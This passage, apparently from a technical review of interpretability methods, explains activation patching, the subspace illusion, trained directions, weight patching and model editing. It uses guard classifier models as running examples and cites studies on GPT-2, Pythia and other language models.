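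Their main proposal applies to trained patches. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, trains a subspace so that patching it produces the output a hypothesis predicts. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for patched states that differ from a realistic target:

penalty = ½‖h_patched − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_patched, h_target).

The target is the average of real states that have the properties the patched state should have. For example, if a patch on a guard should keep the word "kill" but make the intent benign, the target could be the average state over prompts like "How can I kill a process?".

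In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty made the patched states more natural without reducing the patch's accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version that used only the penalty reduced the distance between natural and patched states from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The subspaces also transferred better to classes outside the training set.

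The penalty lowers the risk of activating a silent pathway but can't rule it out, and it treats harmless and harmful differences alike. It also applies only when something is being trained. An ordinary patch involves no training, but the researcher can still measure how far the patched state is from natural ones, check whether normally silent units become active, and vary the context.

### The subspace illusion in two dimensions

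A directional patch changes the state along only one direction v, a vector of length 1:

a_patched = a_base + [v · (a_source − a_base)] v.

The number in brackets is the difference between the two runs along v. The components perpendicular to v keep their values from the base run. Researchers use such patches to test whether the direction v represents a feature, such as harmful intent in a guard model.

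*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this test can give a positive result for a direction the model doesn't use. Suppose a state has two coordinates, x and y. Inputs change only x, and the output equals y. The base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0), so the output is 0 in both runs.

| Patch | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, 0) | 0 |
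| whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| along x | (1, 0) | 0 |
| along y | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The difference between the runs is (2, 0), and its component along v = (1, 1)/√2 is √2. The patch therefore adds √2 · v = (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). This changes the output, although patching the whole state has no effect. The x part of v makes the component nonzero when the inputs differ, and the y part makes the patch change y, which affects the output. Both parts are needed because the output ignores x and no input changes y.

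Makelov and colleagues call x causally disconnected and y dormant. A search optimized for a large effect on the output can easily combine the two and then appear to have found the feature.

#### The illusion in GPT-2

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small using the sentences about John and Mary. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether later heads should ignore the first or the second name. The team swapped the first two names in each sentence, then used distributed alignment search to find a direction that would transfer this signal and make the model choose the repeated name, "John".

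They did this in the hidden activations of the feed-forward block in layer 8, which earlier work had found to be unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names, with the share of answers that became the wrong name in brackets. A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name.

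| What the patch replaces at the last token | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| trained direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

In the feed-forward block, the trained direction had a large effect even though patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of that effect disappeared when the team removed the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot affect the block's output. The block has 3,072 hidden activations but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation space is disconnected. Feed-forward blocks in language models are usually wider than the residual stream, so many guards probably have disconnected directions too.

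The direction in the residual stream did much better, keeping most of its effect after the team removed the part that does not affect the attention queries of three name-copying heads. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because everything earlier layers have written at that position passes through it, whereas a signal can bypass a feed-forward block.

Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions wherever a feed-forward block sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found a direction with a strong effect even after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

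### The reply to the illusion argument

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation and argued that such effects can be meaningful. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, they would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

The last two rows of the two-dimensional example show why the mathematics alone cannot settle this. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 1, and patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1. We can therefore describe the same network's state as containing either one disconnected coordinate and one dormant one, or two active signals that cancel out when both change.

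Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but consider cancellation a less likely explanation in real models, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in block after block. The result with random weights supports their view, since random weights cannot contain a mechanism learned for the task.

Part of the objection holds under either description. If patching the whole block has no effect, the block's overall response to the change of prompt did not change the verdict in that base run. A directional patch can show that intervening at that location can change the verdict, but not that the guard distinguishes the two prompts there.

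A backup component could also hide the block's effect. If patching the whole block and any suspected backup together still has no effect, the case for an illusion is stronger.

### How far a trained direction can overshoot

*Whose Effect Is It?* shows that the illusion is an extreme case of a more common problem. Write Δ for a_source − a_base and w for the gradient of m with respect to the state. To a first approximation, a whole-state patch changes m by w·Δ, and a patch along v changes it by (w·v)(v·Δ). The largest possible effect comes from the direction halfway between w and Δ. If the angle between them is θ, then

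largest directional effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

At 45°, the best direction has 1.21 times the effect of the whole state. At 90°, the whole state has no effect but the best direction still does, as in the two-dimensional example. In tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle for the final state was 79.7°, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" also has two fixed answers.

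The training objective determines how much of this potential a trained direction uses. The study covered 14 general models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Directions trained to make the source prompt's answer as likely as possible typically had 1.6 to 3.0 times the effect of the whole final state, depending on the model. Directions trained to match that effect differed from it by a median of 3%.

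The same thing happened in earlier layers. In six small models, trained directions significantly outperformed whole-state patches at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the direction had an effect even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

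In one larger example, Qwen2.5-0.5B processed a movie review. Patching the whole state at the verb after layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the full effect, while patching a trained direction moved it by 86%. Holding later attention weights at their base values reduced the direction's effect to 9% as well. Its advantage came almost entirely from making later positions attend to the verb more than they did under the whole-state patch.

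Directions computed from simple averages are less prone to this problem. On most of the tasks, patching along the average difference between two groups had an effect close to that of patching the whole state. A direction trained on a guard's verdicts is riskier, so a report of its effect should include the effect of patching the whole state at the same location. Measuring that takes only a few extra runs.

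Comparing effect sizes doesn't catch every illusion. Makelov and colleagues give a three-coordinate example in which patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. Removing the disconnected part of a direction is therefore a useful second test. Neither study included a guard or chat model.

### The location of an effect and its origin

Patching a component can change the guard's verdict even if that component only passes on what an earlier one computed. This matters to a developer who wants to know what fine-tuning changed when it turned a general model into a guard.

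Suppose fine-tuning changed only head A, so that it writes 1 instead of 0 on the bomb prompt. A later head B, which is unchanged, copies A's value into b, and m = 6b − 3. The developer runs the original model on the bomb prompt and transfers one thing at a time from the guard.

| Transferred from the guard | m in the original model |
|---|---|
| nothing | −3 |
| head A's activation | +3 |
| head B's activation | +3 |
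| head A's weights | +3 |
| head B's weights | −3 |

Activation patching finds both heads, A and B, because B's activation in the guard already contains A's contribution. Transferring weights finds only A, the head that fine-tuning changed.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose this second kind of transfer in *Weight Patching*. They compared a base language model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, so their results don't concern guards. They kept the prompt fixed and replaced the weights of one attention head or neuron at a time. They scored each transfer by how closely the state at a chosen layer matched a direction for instruction following, as a share of the gap between the two models.

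Combined with activation patches, the results suggested that components in early layers supply the signal, heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into a response. A map based only on activations could make the middle heads appear responsible for a change that fine-tuning made in earlier layers.

Weight transfers can find only what differs between the two models, so they miss any ability the base model already had. They also create an artificial mixture of weights, and transferring heads one at a time can miss those that work only together. Sun and colleagues scored an internal state along one direction, so a guard study should also measure m.

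### The best place to edit

The place where a patch has the largest effect may not be the best place to edit a model. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit facts in GPT models. Their editing method adds pqᵀ to a feed-forward block's output weights W, where p and q are vectors chosen so that the block produces the new fact. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that such edits can work even in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored.

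The subspace illusion could explain this. Makelov and colleagues approximated these edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along a single direction, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. They scored each intervention by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, with 1 as the maximum. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed through a normally inactive pathway, whether or not the layer helps recall the fact.

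The edit is meant to change the model, so this need not be a flaw. But the edit's success is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

An edit to a guard could have the same ambiguity. For example, a developer might edit a guard to stop it from flagging "How can I kill a process?". The edit might add a new signal that cancels the effect of "kill" in that sentence without removing the original cause, so a different wording could still trigger a false alarm. A better way to choose where to edit would be to try several layers and test each edited guard on new wordings and on harmful prompts it should still flag.

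### Stability across models

Even a sound patching result may not carry over to another model. In the SSU-Bench study, for example, the last token began to determine the verdict about 54% to 70% of the way through the network, depending on which of the three models was tested.

The effects of trained directions can vary much more. *Whose Effect Is It?* repeated an earlier experiment in which a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B produced 109.8% of the whole-state effect. The new estimate for that model was 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%, so it is unclear whether the direction outperformed the whole state. Across seven models, the estimates ranged from 79% to 199%.

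The broadest evidence comes from *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which tested steering methods that grew out of patching on up to 36 language models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks included translating words and naming a country's capital. Models usually do these tasks better after seeing a few examples, which the methods try to replace with an internal vector.

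A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain examples. The researcher selects the heads by patching, then adds the vector to a run without examples. A task vector, which is simpler, is the whole state from a prompt with examples, pasted into one layer of a run without them. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

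| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are generous because the team used the best layer for each combination. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. In one version of Mistral 7B, the function vector for capitals had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. The original method was based on the assumption that a few heads would be enough.

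Fine-tuned models did better on average than their base models with function vectors, but worse with task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architectures and found no clear pattern.

The study tested whether one vector can reproduce a behaviour, which is harder than showing that a component contributes to it. A head could help cause a verdict in one guard even if no vector built from a few heads works across models. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a layer or head found in Llama Guard has the same role in Qwen3Guard.

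### Stability across prompts and metrics

Trained directions also depend on the prompts used to find them. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search could overfit when the training sentences contained only a few names, so they tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. A direction trained on a guard needs a similar test, with new requests and new wording around them.

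In *Whose Effect Is It?*, a direction's advantage over the whole state often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction or template. It sometimes remained on new examples of the same kind, so a test on held-out prompts with the same template may be too easy.

The choice of metric can hide these differences. A study that counted only changed answers might have dismissed the misleading direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block. Accuracy can also make a trained direction look equivalent to a whole-state patch. In 1,103 tests at the final state, the trained direction moved the answer further than the whole state did, but in 317 of those tests both patches produced the intended answer on every test pair.
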